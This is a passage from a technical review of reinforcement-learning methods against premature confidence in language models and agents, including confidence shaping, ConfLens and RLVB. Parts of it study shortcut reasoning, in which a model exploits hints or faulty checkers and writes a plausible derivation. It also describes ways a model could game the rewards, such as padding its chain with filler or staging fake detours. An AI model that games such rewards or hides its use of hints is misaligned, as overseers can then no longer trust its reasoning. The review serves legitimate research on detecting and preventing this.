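Gai and colleagues propose two factors that could explain why the effect varies. Reasoning utility is how much more accurate a model is when its confidence builds gradually than when it commits early. They estimate it by training one model towards gradual confidence and another towards early confidence, then comparing their accuracy. Reasoning accessibility is how likely the model is, early in training, to write chains in which its confidence builds gradually. Premature confidence after training should be lowest when both factors are high.

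They tested this on four versions of Countdown. Two versions had similar utility, and the model ended up less prematurely confident on the one with higher accessibility. The other two had similar accessibility, and the model ended up less prematurely confident on the one with higher utility. This evidence is thin because there was only one comparison for each factor. As tasks became harder, accessibility fell steadily, while utility rose at first and then fell once the model failed whichever way it reasoned.

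The Qwen3 results would fit this account. Those models already had a thinking mode, so they could easily produce long reasoning, which helps on AIME problems. The Countdown experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, which has no such mode.

### How the shaping works

Progressive confidence shaping adds a step to GRPO:

1. The model writes a group of eight responses to a question, and GRPO computes their advantages as usual.
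2. A program cuts each chain of thought at 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length.
3. At each cut, the model has to give an answer ten times. The shares of correct answers are *c*₀ to *c*₅.
4. The program computes a premature-confidence score, *S*, from these shares.
5. It multiplies *S* by a coefficient η and subtracts the result from the advantage of every token in the response.

The score is

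*S* = 0.5*c*₀ + 0.3*c*₁ + 0.1*c*₂ − 0.1*c*₃ − 0.3*c*₄ − 0.5*c*₅

Suppose the six shares are 0, 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. Then *S* = 0.02 − 0.05 − 0.24 − 0.50 = −0.77. Subtracting a negative number raises the advantage, so this response receives a bonus of 0.77η.

The weights add up to zero, so a trajectory that stays at the same height throughout scores zero, however high it is. The bonus can also be written in terms of the gains between cuts:

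−*S* = 0.5(*c*₁ − *c*₀) + 0.8(*c*₂ − *c*₁) + 0.9(*c*₃ − *c*₂) + 0.8(*c*₄ − *c*₃) + 0.5(*c*₅ − *c*₄)

A gain between the 40% and 60% cuts therefore earns the most. The progress reward, by contrast, depends only on the total gain, not on where in the chain the gains occur.

| Chain | Share of correct forced answers | Change in advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Builds up gradually, as above | 0, 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1 | +0.77η |
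| Finds the answer in the middle | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | +0.90η |
| Finds it in the first fifth | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | +0.50η |
| Finds it in the last fifth | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | +0.50η |
| Right from the start | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| Wrong from start to finish | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Loses the right answer in the middle | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | −0.90η |

The method penalises early confidence less than its description suggests. A response that is right from the first word gets no bonus, but nothing is deducted either. It is still at a disadvantage if other responses to the same question earn the bonus. The score also doesn't particularly reward gradual progress. A sudden insight halfway through earns more than steady progress, and an answer found in the first fifth of the response earns as much as one found in the last fifth.

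The largest weight on early confidence, the 0.5 on *c*₀, also has little effect on which responses training favours. The model has written nothing at the 0% cut, so *c*₀ is about the same for every response to a question, like the starting value in the progress reward.

The shaping doesn't single out early commitment to a wrong answer either. If a model settles on £96 for the jacket and keeps that answer to the end, nearly all its forced answers are wrong, so the shaping adds almost nothing to the ordinary penalty for a wrong answer. It does give some wrong responses partial credit. If the shares are 0, 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, the model reached the right answer late and then lost it, and the response earns a bonus of 0.2η.

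### Accuracy with and without shaping

The table gives results for ordinary GRPO and the shaped version, in per cent. ScienceQA is a set of multiple-choice science questions. DAPO is a set of mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only those that the untrained model solved less than 40% of the time. HMMT is a mathematics competition.

| Test | Model | Measure | GRPO | With shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
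| Countdown, easier | Qwen2.5-3B | Pass@1 | 79.2 | 81.4 |
| Countdown, harder | Qwen2.5-3B | Pass@1 | 19.1 | 61.1 |
| Countdown, harder | Qwen2.5-3B | Pass@128 | 24.0 | 81.2 |
| ScienceQA | Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy | 68.5 | 72.6 |
| ScienceQA | Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | 73.9 | 76.8 |
| ScienceQA | Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | 71.7 | 77.5 |
| DAPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Pass@1 | 32.2 | 35.1 |
| DAPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Pass@512 | 59.1 | 61.3 |
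| AIME 2025 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Pass@64 | 36.7 | 43.3 |
| HMMT, February 2025 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Pass@64 | 10.0 | 16.7 |

Part of the large gain on the harder Countdown task may come from a poor baseline. Pass@128 was only 5 points above Pass@1 for the model trained with ordinary GRPO, so it must have failed in much the same way in nearly every sample. An appendix also lists this baseline as about 30%, not 19.1%, which would reduce the gain from 42 points to 31. Repeated training runs would show whether ordinary GRPO usually gets stuck like this.

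On this task η was 0.01, so the shaping bonus could change an advantage by at most 0.009. When one response in eight is correct, ordinary GRPO gives the correct response an advantage of about +2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4, and the bonus hardly alters these values. It probably matters more when all eight responses are wrong, because GRPO then gives no signal, while the bonus can still favour responses that came close.

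Gai and colleagues tested this by shaping only the responses with correct final answers, which removes the partial credit for wrong ones. Accuracy still rose by 24.0 points, and they conclude that punishing premature confidence is enough to produce large gains. However, correct responses usually get a positive bonus, which is at least 0.5η if confidence rises from 0 to 1 without falling. The shaping therefore reinforces correct responses in general, as well as those that become confident later. A control that gave every correct response the same small bonus would separate the two effects.

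The AIME and HMMT mathematics competitions have 30 problems each, so each gain at Pass@64 amounts to only two more problems solved. The researchers also used HMMT performance to choose which checkpoint of the 1.5-billion-parameter model to evaluate, so the HMMT result is not an independent test. The DAPO result is more reliable because its test set has 500 problems. On that set, the shaped model roughly matched the accuracy of ordinary GRPO with half as many samples, scoring 45.2% at Pass@8 compared with 44.9% at Pass@16.

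On ScienceQA, the three models gained 4.1, 2.9 and 5.8 points, from smallest to largest. This is weak evidence for Gai and colleagues' claim that larger models benefit more, because the middle-sized model gained the least and the largest started from a weak baseline. Ordinary GRPO had left the largest model 2.2 points below the 4-billion-parameter model. All the models in these experiments had at most 8 billion parameters.

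The method needs "no external labels", according to the abstract, but this applies only to labels for single steps. The shaping still compares every forced answer with the correct final answer. Ordinary GRPO needs the same answers, so this adds no labelling work, but the method can't be used on questions whose answers a program cannot check. It also takes more computation. With eight responses per question, six cuts per response and ten samples per cut, each Countdown question requires 480 forced answers. In the science and mathematics experiments, the researchers reduced the computation by calculating the probability of the correct answer directly.

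### Whether the reasoning improved

Shaping lowered the premature-confidence score on the harder Countdown task, from −0.018 with ordinary GRPO to −0.298. But shaping optimises this score directly, and the score also depends on accuracy, because a response that never reaches the right answer scores zero. If wrong responses contributed nothing, the average for correct responses would have fallen from about −0.09 to −0.49. This suggests that confidence did build later in correct responses.

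The share of responses with flaws fell from 93.5% to 45.5% on the same task. Most of that drop follows from the higher accuracy, because the monitor automatically counts a wrong equation as a flaw. The shares among correct responses are more informative:

| Test | Model | Correct responses with flaws, GRPO (%) | With shaping (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, easier | Qwen2.5-3B | 11.2 | 3.1 |
| Countdown, harder | Qwen2.5-3B | 23.5 | 9.2 |
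| ScienceQA | Qwen3-1.7B | 58.3 | 43.4 |

These are sizeable improvements. The shaped models also answered more questions correctly, so their correct responses probably include harder questions. This makes the lower rates more convincing. But more than two in five of the correct science answers came with flawed reasoning.

Gai and colleagues also tested whether models mention outside influences on their answers. They inserted misleading hints into mathematics questions, such as a wrong answer attributed to an authority, and searched the reasoning chains for words that acknowledged the hint. With shaping, acknowledgement rose from 15.2% to 22.2% on AIME and from 5.4% to 8.2% on GSM-Hard, a harder version of GSM8K. They suggest that a model that commits early tends to use the hint without mentioning it, whereas one that deliberates is more likely to discuss it.

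Most chains still did not mention the hint, though in some of these the model may have ignored it. The rate also counts mentions whether or not the model followed the hint. More frequent mentions are useful to someone reading the chain, but they don't show that the hint had less influence.

### Could a model learn to look unsure early?

The reward is based on forced answers, so hedging words such as "perhaps" earn nothing by themselves. To earn a bonus, a model that already knows the answer would have to write something that makes its own forced answers wrong. The reward therefore gives it an incentive to argue for a wrong candidate at first and then correct itself. If the shares were 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, the response would earn a bonus of 0.4η, whereas a response that was right throughout would earn none.

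A model can raise its bonus more easily by padding the chain. The cuts fall at fixed percentages of the chain's length, so filler at the start moves an early answer towards the middle. Suppose a chain of 100 tokens reaches the answer at token 15. With 60 tokens of filler in front, the answer would come at token 75 of 160, or 47% of the way through, and the bonus would rise from 0.5η to 0.9η with no change in the reasoning.

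The lower flaw rates are some evidence that staged detours were not common. On Countdown, the monitor looked for valid approaches that the model had abandoned without good reason, which would catch some staged detours but not filler. A direct test would be to train small classifiers to predict the final answer from the model's activations, as Boppana and colleagues did. If the classifiers could do this long before the forced answers revealed the final answer, the model's confidence would only appear to develop late.

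### An earlier reward for rising confidence

*PACR* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) had already rewarded chains of reasoning in which the correct answer becomes more probable. After each step, roughly a sentence long, the method computes the change in the log-probability of the correct answer. A simple version adds a reward for the share of steps with a positive change. A more detailed version credits each step with the gains from that step and later ones, scaled to between 0 and 1 across the group of sampled chains.

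The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests over three training runs, in per cent. The baseline is DR-GRPO.

| Model | DR-GRPO | Share of rising steps | Credit for each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 41.7 | 42.6 | 44.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 51.0 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.6 | 55.3 | 57.6 |

For the two Qwen2.5 models, most of the gain from step credit (2.0 of 2.5 points for one and 2.7 of 3.0 for the other) comes from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems.

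Yoon and colleagues also offer a proof that sound reasoning raises confidence on average. The proof assumes a model that has been told the correct answer and writes steps leading to it. On average, these steps do not lower the probability that a model without the answer assigns to it. But rationalising a known answer also involves writing steps that lead to it. The proof doesn't show that a step which raises the probability is sound.

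Their comparison of rewards and penalties is more relevant to shaping. When they let steps with below-average gains receive negative advantages, the model learned faster at first but levelled off at a lower accuracy than with positive step rewards alone. They think the penalties cut exploration short. The two versions also scaled the rewards differently, so the penalties may not be the only cause. The result is still a reason to be careful with stronger penalties on early confidence, which could make a model settle on a narrow set of strategies.

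### ConfLens: detecting early commitment without the correct answer

A reward based on the correct answer can't detect that a model has settled on a wrong one. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe ConfLens, a detector that doesn't need the correct answer. They use it to find shortcut reasoning, in which a model takes its answer from a hint or exploits a loophole and then writes a plausible derivation.

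After each reasoning step, the program forces an answer, as in the truncation test, but reads only the model's probabilities for the first token. It then computes

score = Σ *p* log *p*

over the whole vocabulary. This is the negative of the entropy, so it is close to zero when the model puts nearly all its probability on one token and lower when it hesitates among several. With natural logarithms, a model that gives one token 90% and another 10% scores −0.33, and one that is evenly split among four scores −1.39. ConfLens plots the score against the position in the chain and uses the area under the curve. A large area means that the model committed early.

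The score covers only the first token of the answer. If a model writes numbers digit by digit and splits its probability between 15 and 16, it can still give the first digit, 1, a probability near 100%. The problem is probably worse for long answers, and ConfLens did worse on code questions than on mathematics questions.

Zhang and colleagues created shortcut reasoning in three ways. First, they gave the correct answer in the prompt as a Stanford professor's opinion. Second, they trained the model on questions that contained a hidden clue. In mathematics, each question's index number was its answer. Third, they trained it with a faulty checker that also accepted, for example, any number divisible by 5. A response counted as a shortcut if it passed only because of the hint or the loophole.

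The table shows detection results for Qwen2.5-3B. F1 combines the share of shortcuts that a method catches with the share of its alarms that are correct; a perfect score is 1. GPT-4o reads the text of the response. TRACE, an earlier method, repeatedly samples forced answers along the chain.

| Setting | GPT-4o | TRACE | ConfLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, stated hint | 0.641 | 0.658 | 0.732 |
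| Mathematics, hidden clue | 0.622 | 0.902 | 0.904 |
| Mathematics, faulty checker | 0.602 | 0.908 | 0.906 |
| Code, stated hint | 0.627 | 0.626 | 0.633 |
| Code, hidden clue | 0.384 | 0.658 | 0.748 |
| Code, faulty checker | 0.522 | 0.738 | 0.796 |

ConfLens detected shortcuts about as well as TRACE on mathematics and usually better on code. It was also much faster, taking 0.35 seconds per mathematics question compared with 3.82 for TRACE, because it uses probabilities instead of sampling answers. Shortcuts were hard for every method to detect when a code question included a stated hint. In that setting, ConfLens ranked a random shortcut above a random faithful response 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

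The comparison with GPT-4o probably understates what a text monitor can do, because the prompt template included only the response and not the question containing the hint. GPT-4o was also an old model by September 2026.

Tests of other confidence measures show why the choice of reference answer matters. The probability of the correct answer ranked a shortcut above a faithful response 95% of the time with hidden clues in mathematics, but only 10% of the time with the faulty checker, because the model had committed early to a wrong answer. Progressive confidence shaping also uses the correct answer as its reference, so it too misses early commitment to a wrong answer.

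Prompting the model to state its confidence did not work well either. In most settings, stated confidence was lower for shortcut answers than for faithful ones, although forced answers had settled earlier in the shortcut cases.

These results don't establish that ConfLens can find premature closure in ordinary use. In the hint settings, the shortcut cases are questions that the model fails without help, asked with the answer in the prompt. The faithful cases come from questions the researchers had selected to be challenging. An easy question that the model answers correctly at once would also produce a large area, so ConfLens could wrongly flag it as premature closure.

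### Warning a reward model about shortcuts

Many developers use reward models, which score whole responses by how good they seem. Zhang and colleagues tested two reward models on an equal mix of faithful and shortcut responses, some right and some wrong. They accepted or rejected each response using the score threshold that gave the highest accuracy. Among the accepted mathematics responses, the share that were faithful was 9.4 percentage points lower than the share that were correct, and the gap for code was about 7 points. A reward model that scores shortcut responses as highly as faithful ones would reinforce shortcuts in training.

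The remedy leaves the reward model unchanged. When ConfLens flags a response, the program adds a sentence saying the response is probably inconsistent with the model's internal decision-making. This made the accepted responses more faithful and left their accuracy about the same. A version that gave a numerical probability worked less well, perhaps because reward models respond more to the general meaning of a text than to numbers in it.

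Zhang and colleagues applied the warnings only to finished responses from models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. Training a model on the corrected scores would be a harder test, because the model could raise its reward by keeping its first answer token uncertain for longer. This may be easier than faking a detour, since the entropy score does not depend on whether any of the answers the model is considering is right.

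## Teaching agents when to answer: rewards computed from the evidence

An agent can fetch a missing fact, for example by running a search, opening a drawer or asking the user a question. Premature closure in an agent therefore often means that it stops gathering facts too soon, and more reasoning about the same observations would not help. An agent can also settle on one interpretation early and follow it for the rest of the episode. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) calls this premature commitment if it prevents a useful revision.

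*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured early stopping on 5,251 problems where the missing facts were known exactly. In one example, the model knows only that an animal can swim, and the animal could be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Asking whether it has gills is enough to identify the shark, but identifying the penguin takes three questions. The models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, often answered before they had enough facts to determine the answer. On the logic problems, they answered correctly once they had all the missing facts, so their failure was in gathering them. When two facts were missing, the models underestimated the number about four times as often as they overestimated it.

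Ordinary reinforcement learning does not seem to stop agents from answering too early. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (2025), which introduced the SeekBench benchmark, reports that such training made search agents more accurate but did not make their reasoning better grounded in evidence. According to *DoGBench* (2026), a later benchmark on writing documentation, the SeekBench study found that in 76.5% of episodes, trained search agents answered before they had enough evidence.

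### The choice between another step and an answer

Deciding when to answer is an optimal stopping problem. At each turn, the agent either takes a small penalty to gather more evidence or answers with what it has. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a game in which a red cylinder is under one of four cups. The agent has found a green cylinder under cup 1 and nothing under cup 3. The red cylinder is therefore equally likely to be under cup 2 or cup 4, and lifting either one would show which.

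In the tabletop training tasks, each extra turn reduces the value of a correct answer by about 2%. If a correct answer now is worth 1, guessing is worth 0.5 on average, while lifting another cup and then answering is worth 0.98, so the agent should lift the cup. It should guess only if its best answer has more than a 98% chance of being right.

An outcome reward also favours lifting on average, as long as the agent reads the result correctly. But in a single episode, a guess of cup 4 has a 50% chance of earning the full reward, while a careful search that ends in a wrong answer earns nothing. Sin and colleagues' claim that an outcome reward "cannot teach the agent when to commit" is too strong, because the average reward does distinguish waiting from guessing. However, the signal is noisy, and the agent may need many episodes to learn from it.

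A judge that can see the hidden answer gives a lucky guess a higher score than the belief that the evidence supports. Suppose the evidence leaves cups 2 and 4 possible, and the cylinder is under cup 4. The judge scores "cups 2 and 4 are possible" as half true and "only cup 4 is possible" as completely true.

The alternative is to score the agent's action against the evidence it has gathered. The table shows the scores for three possible turns after the first two lifts.

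| Stated belief and action | Score from the evidence | Judge's score for the belief | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cups 2 and 4 possible, lifts cup 2 | 0.00 | 1/2 | Depends on later turns |
| Cups 2 and 4 possible, answers cup 4 | −7.42 | 1/2 | 1 or 0 |
| Only cup 4 possible, answers cup 4 | −7.42 | 1 or 0 | 1 or 0 |

Answering cup 4 scores −7.42 even if the cylinder is there.

### Computing the score

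Sin and colleagues call their method Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Beliefs, or RLVB. It relies on a simulator that knows the rules of the task, including what each action would reveal for every possible hidden answer. The simulator can therefore compute the exact posterior, the probability of each answer given everything the agent has observed:

*b*(θ) ∝ *p*₀(θ) × Πₛ *p*(*o*ₛ | θ, *a*₁, …, *a*ₛ)

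Here θ is a possible hidden answer, *p*₀ is its probability at the start, and *o*ₛ is the observation after action *a*ₛ. In these tasks, each observation is either possible or impossible for a given θ, so the simulator only has to remove the answers that the observations rule out and rescale the probabilities of the rest.

A program called the teacher then looks ahead from this posterior. It values an answer at the logarithm of its chance of being right, after the discount for time. It values a step at the average value of the positions the step could lead to. The teacher chooses to answer with probability

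σ(Δ/τ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/τ))

where Δ is the value of the best answer minus the value of the best step, and τ, set to 0.1, controls how sharply the teacher prefers the better option.

The reward for the agent's action *u* is log π\*(*u* | *b*), the logarithm of the probability that the teacher would choose it. For the cups, answering has a value of ln 0.5 = −0.693 and lifting has a value of ln 0.98 = −0.020. Their difference is −0.673, and dividing by 0.1 gives −6.73, so the teacher would answer only about once in 840 times. It would then have to pick one of two equally likely cups, which halves the probability and gives a log-probability of −7.42. The log-probability of lifting is almost zero. (The two useful lifts count as a single choice, so the teacher's indifference between them costs nothing.)

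This example assumes that whenever the agent answers, it chooses the most probable answer. During training, the teacher measures how well the real agent does this and lowers the value of answering if it does badly.

The reward penalizes answering early much more than answering late. Sin and colleagues write that taking one more step after the evidence has settled the answer lowers the score by only about 0.2, through the time discount. In an appendix, however, they write that the teacher always answers at that point, which would make the penalty for an extra step very large. The trained agents' behaviour fits the first description better, since they often take an extra step to check.

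### Comparing turns after the same history

Ordinary GRPO compares whole episodes. If two episodes begin with the same two lifts and end by guessing different cups, training encourages the lifts in one and discourages them in the other. RLVB avoids this by stopping at one history (the actions and observations so far) and sampling 32 versions of the next turn, or 64 if the teacher rejects the actions in all of the first 32. It weights each version by its reward minus the average reward of the others.

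Suppose three of four sampled turns lift a useful cup and one answers. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and −7.42, and the weights are proportional to +2.47 for each lift and −7.42 for the answer. All four turns come after the same evidence, so the difference in reward can't be due to an easier game or luckier observations. RLVB does not divide by the standard deviation, so a large penalty remains large.

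Before each action, the agent also writes a short belief line, such as "Possible: cups 2, 4". The reward does not depend on this line, but training still affects it by making the whole text of a successful turn more probable. A variant called RLVB (EM) weights turns by the exponential of their reward and also scores the belief line. It took 32 to 44% of the main version's computing time but was less accurate on average.

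### Results on three benchmarks

Sin and colleagues trained three small models that can read images, two with 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. The training used HiddenGames, a set of seven tasks that includes the cups, a version of Minesweeper and searches for hidden rooms or targets. They tested the models on 756 new games from these tasks.

They did not train on the other two benchmarks. In Pro-Worlds, the agent moves a small window over a large picture and must identify the picture from eight or ten options, using at most 35 moves. RoboQuest has ten kitchen tasks, such as finding the odd parcel by weighing. Its possible states can't be listed, so the exact posterior, and therefore the reward, can't be computed. RoboQuest tests whether the training carries over to such tasks.

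The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three models.

| Method | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 24.7 | 17.4 | 34.7 |
| Untrained, with a belief line | 28.8 | 20.9 | 38.4 |
| GRPO, outcome reward | 26.8 | 15.1 | 32.0 |
| PPO, outcome reward | 24.4 | 12.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO, outcome reward and a judge of beliefs | 30.9 | 20.4 | 49.1 |
| RLVB (EM) | 34.5 | 27.9 | 45.7 |
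| RLVB | 38.6 | 30.2 | 59.3 |

RLVB improved all three models on all three benchmarks, by 17.1 points on average. GRPO and PPO with an outcome reward lowered average accuracy by 1.0 and 5.1 points. Part of the reason is that many GRPO groups contained no successful episode and so gave no signal. After 50 updates, 19 to 53% of GRPO groups still gave no signal, depending on the model, compared with 2 to 14% of groups with RLVB.

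Average accuracy differed by 18.1 points between GRPO and RLVB, but the reward may not explain all of the gap. The GRPO agents didn't write a belief line, and writing one raised the untrained models' accuracy by 3.8 points without any training. RLVB's training episodes also included some of the teacher's moves, so the agent saw positions it might not have reached alone. Results varied by up to 4 points between training runs, which is small compared with the main gains.

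The judge-based method is the fairer comparison for the belief line, since its agents also stated their beliefs. RLVB beat it by 9.3 points on average and, on one model, took about 74 hours of GPU time, compared with 120 for the judge-based method. But the judge scored only beliefs, and the decision to continue or answer still depended on the outcome reward, so the comparison doesn't show how a judge would do if it scored that decision directly from the evidence.

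### Fewer premature answers, except on Pro-Worlds

Sin and colleagues count an answer as premature if the most probable answer had a posterior below 0.95 when the agent answered. On RoboQuest, they instead count an answer as premature if the agent had not yet observed everything the task required. The table gives the percentage of answers that were premature, as a range over the three models.

| Method | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
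|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 80.8–97.4 | 98.0–100 | 52.8–72.1 |
| Untrained, with a belief line | 64.2–95.1 | 95.8–100 | 48.5–61.8 |
| PPO with a judge of beliefs | 58.9–94.3 | 91.0–100 | 29.5–59.3 |
| RLVB | 34.5–43.1 | 83.7–90.4 | 20.0–28.9 |

On Pro-Worlds, 84 to 90% of answers were still premature after training. Of the 2,275 premature answers the three trained models gave there, at least 1,423 (63%) came after the agent had used all 35 moves and still saw several possible answers. At that point it could only guess, so these answers don't show a failure to learn when to stop.

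The agents waited to answer but searched badly. The teacher identified every picture, taking 14.7 moves on average, while the trained agents used 29 to 34 moves and gathered enough evidence in only 10 to 14% of games. About one in twenty of their moves added any evidence, roughly the same as before training.

The reward helps to explain this. In most training tasks, a useless step scored only about 0.2 below the best one, whereas an early answer scored several points lower. For one model, Sin and colleagues added rules that penalised useless steps more heavily. The share of steps that added evidence rose from 21% to 28% on HiddenGames but stayed at 5% on Pro-Worlds. Accuracy improved significantly only on RoboQuest, by 2.9 points.

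When useless steps carry little penalty, training can also produce an agent that never answers. The trained agents ended 19% of their HiddenGames episodes without an answer, up from 7% before training, and almost all of these unanswered episodes were in Minesweeper. They solved 0.2% of the Minesweeper games, down from 1.3% before training.

The problem was worse in a variant that played new games before every training update. As the agent answered less often, its games grew from about 5 turns to 20, and it then trained on these longer games. On five HiddenGames tasks, it ended half of its test episodes without answering, compared with 18% for the standard version of the same model. On the tabletop tasks, it had enough evidence to answer in all 63 of its unanswered episodes.

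### What the agents learned

An agent could improve by understanding its observations better, choosing more informative steps or waiting for more evidence before it answers. Sin and colleagues separated these explanations by grouping answers according to how much evidence the agent had. The table pools results from the three models. It shows the percentage of episodes in which the agent answered with sufficient evidence and splits the gain in accuracy into two parts, in percentage points.

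| Benchmark | Sufficient evidence, untrained | Sufficient evidence, RLVB | Gain from having more evidence | Gain at the same level of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenGames | 8 | 51 | +26.7 | −8.5 |
| Pro-Worlds | 0.4 | 12 | +15.8 | −2.8 |
| RoboQuest | 36 | 74 | +31.8 | +0.3 |

The HiddenGames and RoboQuest figures each leave out two tasks. The whole improvement came from the agents having more evidence when they answered. With the same amount of evidence, the trained agents were no more accurate, and on HiddenGames they were less accurate.

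Untrained agents often wrote in their belief lines that several answers were possible and then chose one anyway. On turns where the evidence was insufficient and the belief line named several answers, untrained agents answered 3 to 68% of the time, depending on the model and task, compared with 0.1 to 2.2% for trained agents.

In one cups game, an untrained agent wrote that a pink cylinder was under cup 2 or cup 3 before lifting any cups. It then answered cup 3, which was wrong. In the same game, the trained agent lifted cup 2 and found nothing, then lifted cup 1, found the cylinder and answered correctly.

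On the tabletop tasks, the trained agents answered on about 79% of the turns where their line named a single answer, whether or not the evidence supported it, so they had not simply become reluctant to answer. They can still answer too early, because they wait until they believe the matter is settled, and that belief can be wrong. On the other tasks, they also became less willing to answer when their line named a single answer too soon, so some of the improvement there came from general caution.

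Training did not consistently improve the average accuracy of the belief lines. On HiddenGames, one model's lines named exactly the remaining answers on 60% of turns, up from 48%, while the other two models' lines became slightly less accurate. These averages are hard to compare because the trained agents spent more time in later positions, with more observations to track. When Sin and colleagues compared only positions that both agents had reached with several answers still possible, the trained agents' lines were more accurate in all nine comparisons. This suggests that training did affect how agents kept track of the evidence.

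Some errors came from misreading the images. In another cups game, a trained agent had to find an orange cylinder. It lifted cups 1, 2 and 3 and correctly ruled each one out. Lifting cup 4 revealed the orange cylinder, so the agent was right to stop there, but it described the cylinder as yellow and answered cup 5. Wrong answers despite sufficient evidence rose from 2–4% of episodes before training to 10–15% afterwards, partly because the agents reached sufficient evidence far more often.

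Sin and colleagues conclude that training taught the agents to act on their beliefs. The pattern fits that explanation, but the same reasoning could also produce both the line and the action, without the line affecting the action. A more direct test would be to replace a line that names one cup with a line that names two and check whether the agent then keeps searching.

### Rewarding the stated belief

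Sin and colleagues used one of their 4-billion-parameter models to test whether rewarding accurate beliefs would remedy agents' failure to act on their beliefs. The three training runs in the table used the same number of sampled positions, which was smaller than in the main experiment. All figures are accuracy in per cent.

| Reward | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.5 | 18.2 | 34.0 |
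| Action only | 35.3 | 23.9 | 55.5 |
| Action and belief | 35.9 | 21.7 | 45.8 |
| Belief only | 24.6 | 14.6 | 19.7 |

Rewarding only the belief left accuracy unchanged on HiddenGames and lowered it on the other two benchmarks. This version also lacked a rule that stops training from reinforcing actions the teacher considers very poor, because that rule requires scoring the action. The last row therefore differs from the others in more than the reward.

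On HiddenGames, adding the belief reward to the action reward made the agent's lines accurate on 57% of turns instead of 39%. But it also made the agent trust them too much. When its line named a single answer, the agent answered 98% of the time if the evidence supported this and 95% of the time if it did not. With the action reward alone, these figures were 83% and 44%, so the agent could apparently still hesitate when its line was overconfident.

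### Why rejecting the first answer was not enough

A developer might instead leave the model unchanged and have the surrounding software reject its first answer. Sin and colleagues tried this with the untrained models. The software prompted the agent once to check whether its evidence identified the answer. The agent could then repeat the answer, change it or keep working. This resembles budget forcing, except that the agent can use the extra turns to gather new evidence.

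On RoboQuest, the check raised accuracy by 6 to 11 points. On HiddenGames and Pro-Worlds, it made a difference of at most 1.9 points. There seem to be two reasons for the weak results:

- On the tabletop tasks, the agents kept working after only 2 to 17% of the checks and otherwise answered again without new evidence. In separate tests with a belief line, the line already named a single answer in 38 to 72% of the untrained agents' early tabletop answers, so many agents wrongly thought they had finished.
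- On Pro-Worlds, one model kept working after 83% of the checks and made about five more moves each time, but only 5% of those moves added evidence. Its accuracy rose from 20.2% to 22.1%.

Doubling the reasoning limit from 8,192 to 16,384 tokens per turn did not help the untrained models either. Their accuracy changed by between −0.4 and +2.6 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. So the token limit was not causing the agents to answer early.

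Sin and colleagues say their check failed because the software could not read the observations. *When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) describes a more capable system, which lets an agent finish only if the agent links every required claim to evidence in the record of its actions and a program can recompute the claimed value from that evidence. In a test on held-out tasks, Liu's system allowed none of 66 premature, unsupported endings, while a controller based on an existing termination critic allowed 40. Liu's system also completed 97 of the 132 tasks that had sufficient evidence, compared with 92 for the controller.

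A check of this kind can stop an unsupported answer without changing the model, but it works only when a program can reconstruct the claim. That is easier for a number in a database than for the colour of a cylinder in a camera image. The check also tests only whether the record supports the answer, so an error in the record can still get through.

### Rewards for tasks without an exact posterior

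RLVB can train an agent only on tasks whose possible answers and observations follow known rules. Web search does not meet this condition, because no program can list everything the agent might find and the exact probability of finding it. RoboQuest shows that training on games with known rules can carry over to tasks without known rules, but its kitchens are simulated and its models have at most 8 billion parameters. It is unknown how much a large current agent would gain.

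In *ECHO*, Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy (2026) also train with known possibilities, but reward the information gained at each turn instead of imitating a teacher's decision. In their main game, the agent asks questions to find a secret number. If *C* is the set of numbers still possible, the main part of the reward is the fraction that a question eliminates:

*r*ₜ = (|*C*ₜ| − |*C*ₜ₊₁|) / |*C*ₜ|

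When 100 numbers are still possible, an agent that asks whether the number is even gets a reward of 0.5. Asking again gets no reward, even if the agent eventually wins. ECHO compares each question with those asked at the same turn in other episodes. This takes less computation than sampling many turns from every position, but the agent may have gathered different evidence in those episodes. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way found the number about as reliably as frontier models.

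A reward for changes in belief can favour slow progress. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) describes rewards of this general kind that give a higher total for several small updates than for one step that reveals everything. ECHO's elimination term has the same property. With four candidates, ruling out three at once earns 3/4 = 0.75, while ruling them out one at a time earns 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 ≈ 1.08. Nath and colleagues add bonuses for finishing efficiently, which work against this preference for small steps.

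*Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) describes a reward that needs no exact posterior. After each turn, a program measures the probability *b*ₜ that the model itself gives to the correct answer, and the reward is

*r*ₜ = log(*b*ₜ / *b*ₜ₋₁)

If the probability rises from 0.25 to 0.50, the reward for the turn is 0.69. As with the progress reward for chains of thought, the total depends only on the first and last probabilities, so splitting the same progress into smaller updates doesn't increase it. But a model that becomes confident in the correct answer without evidence still gets the reward.

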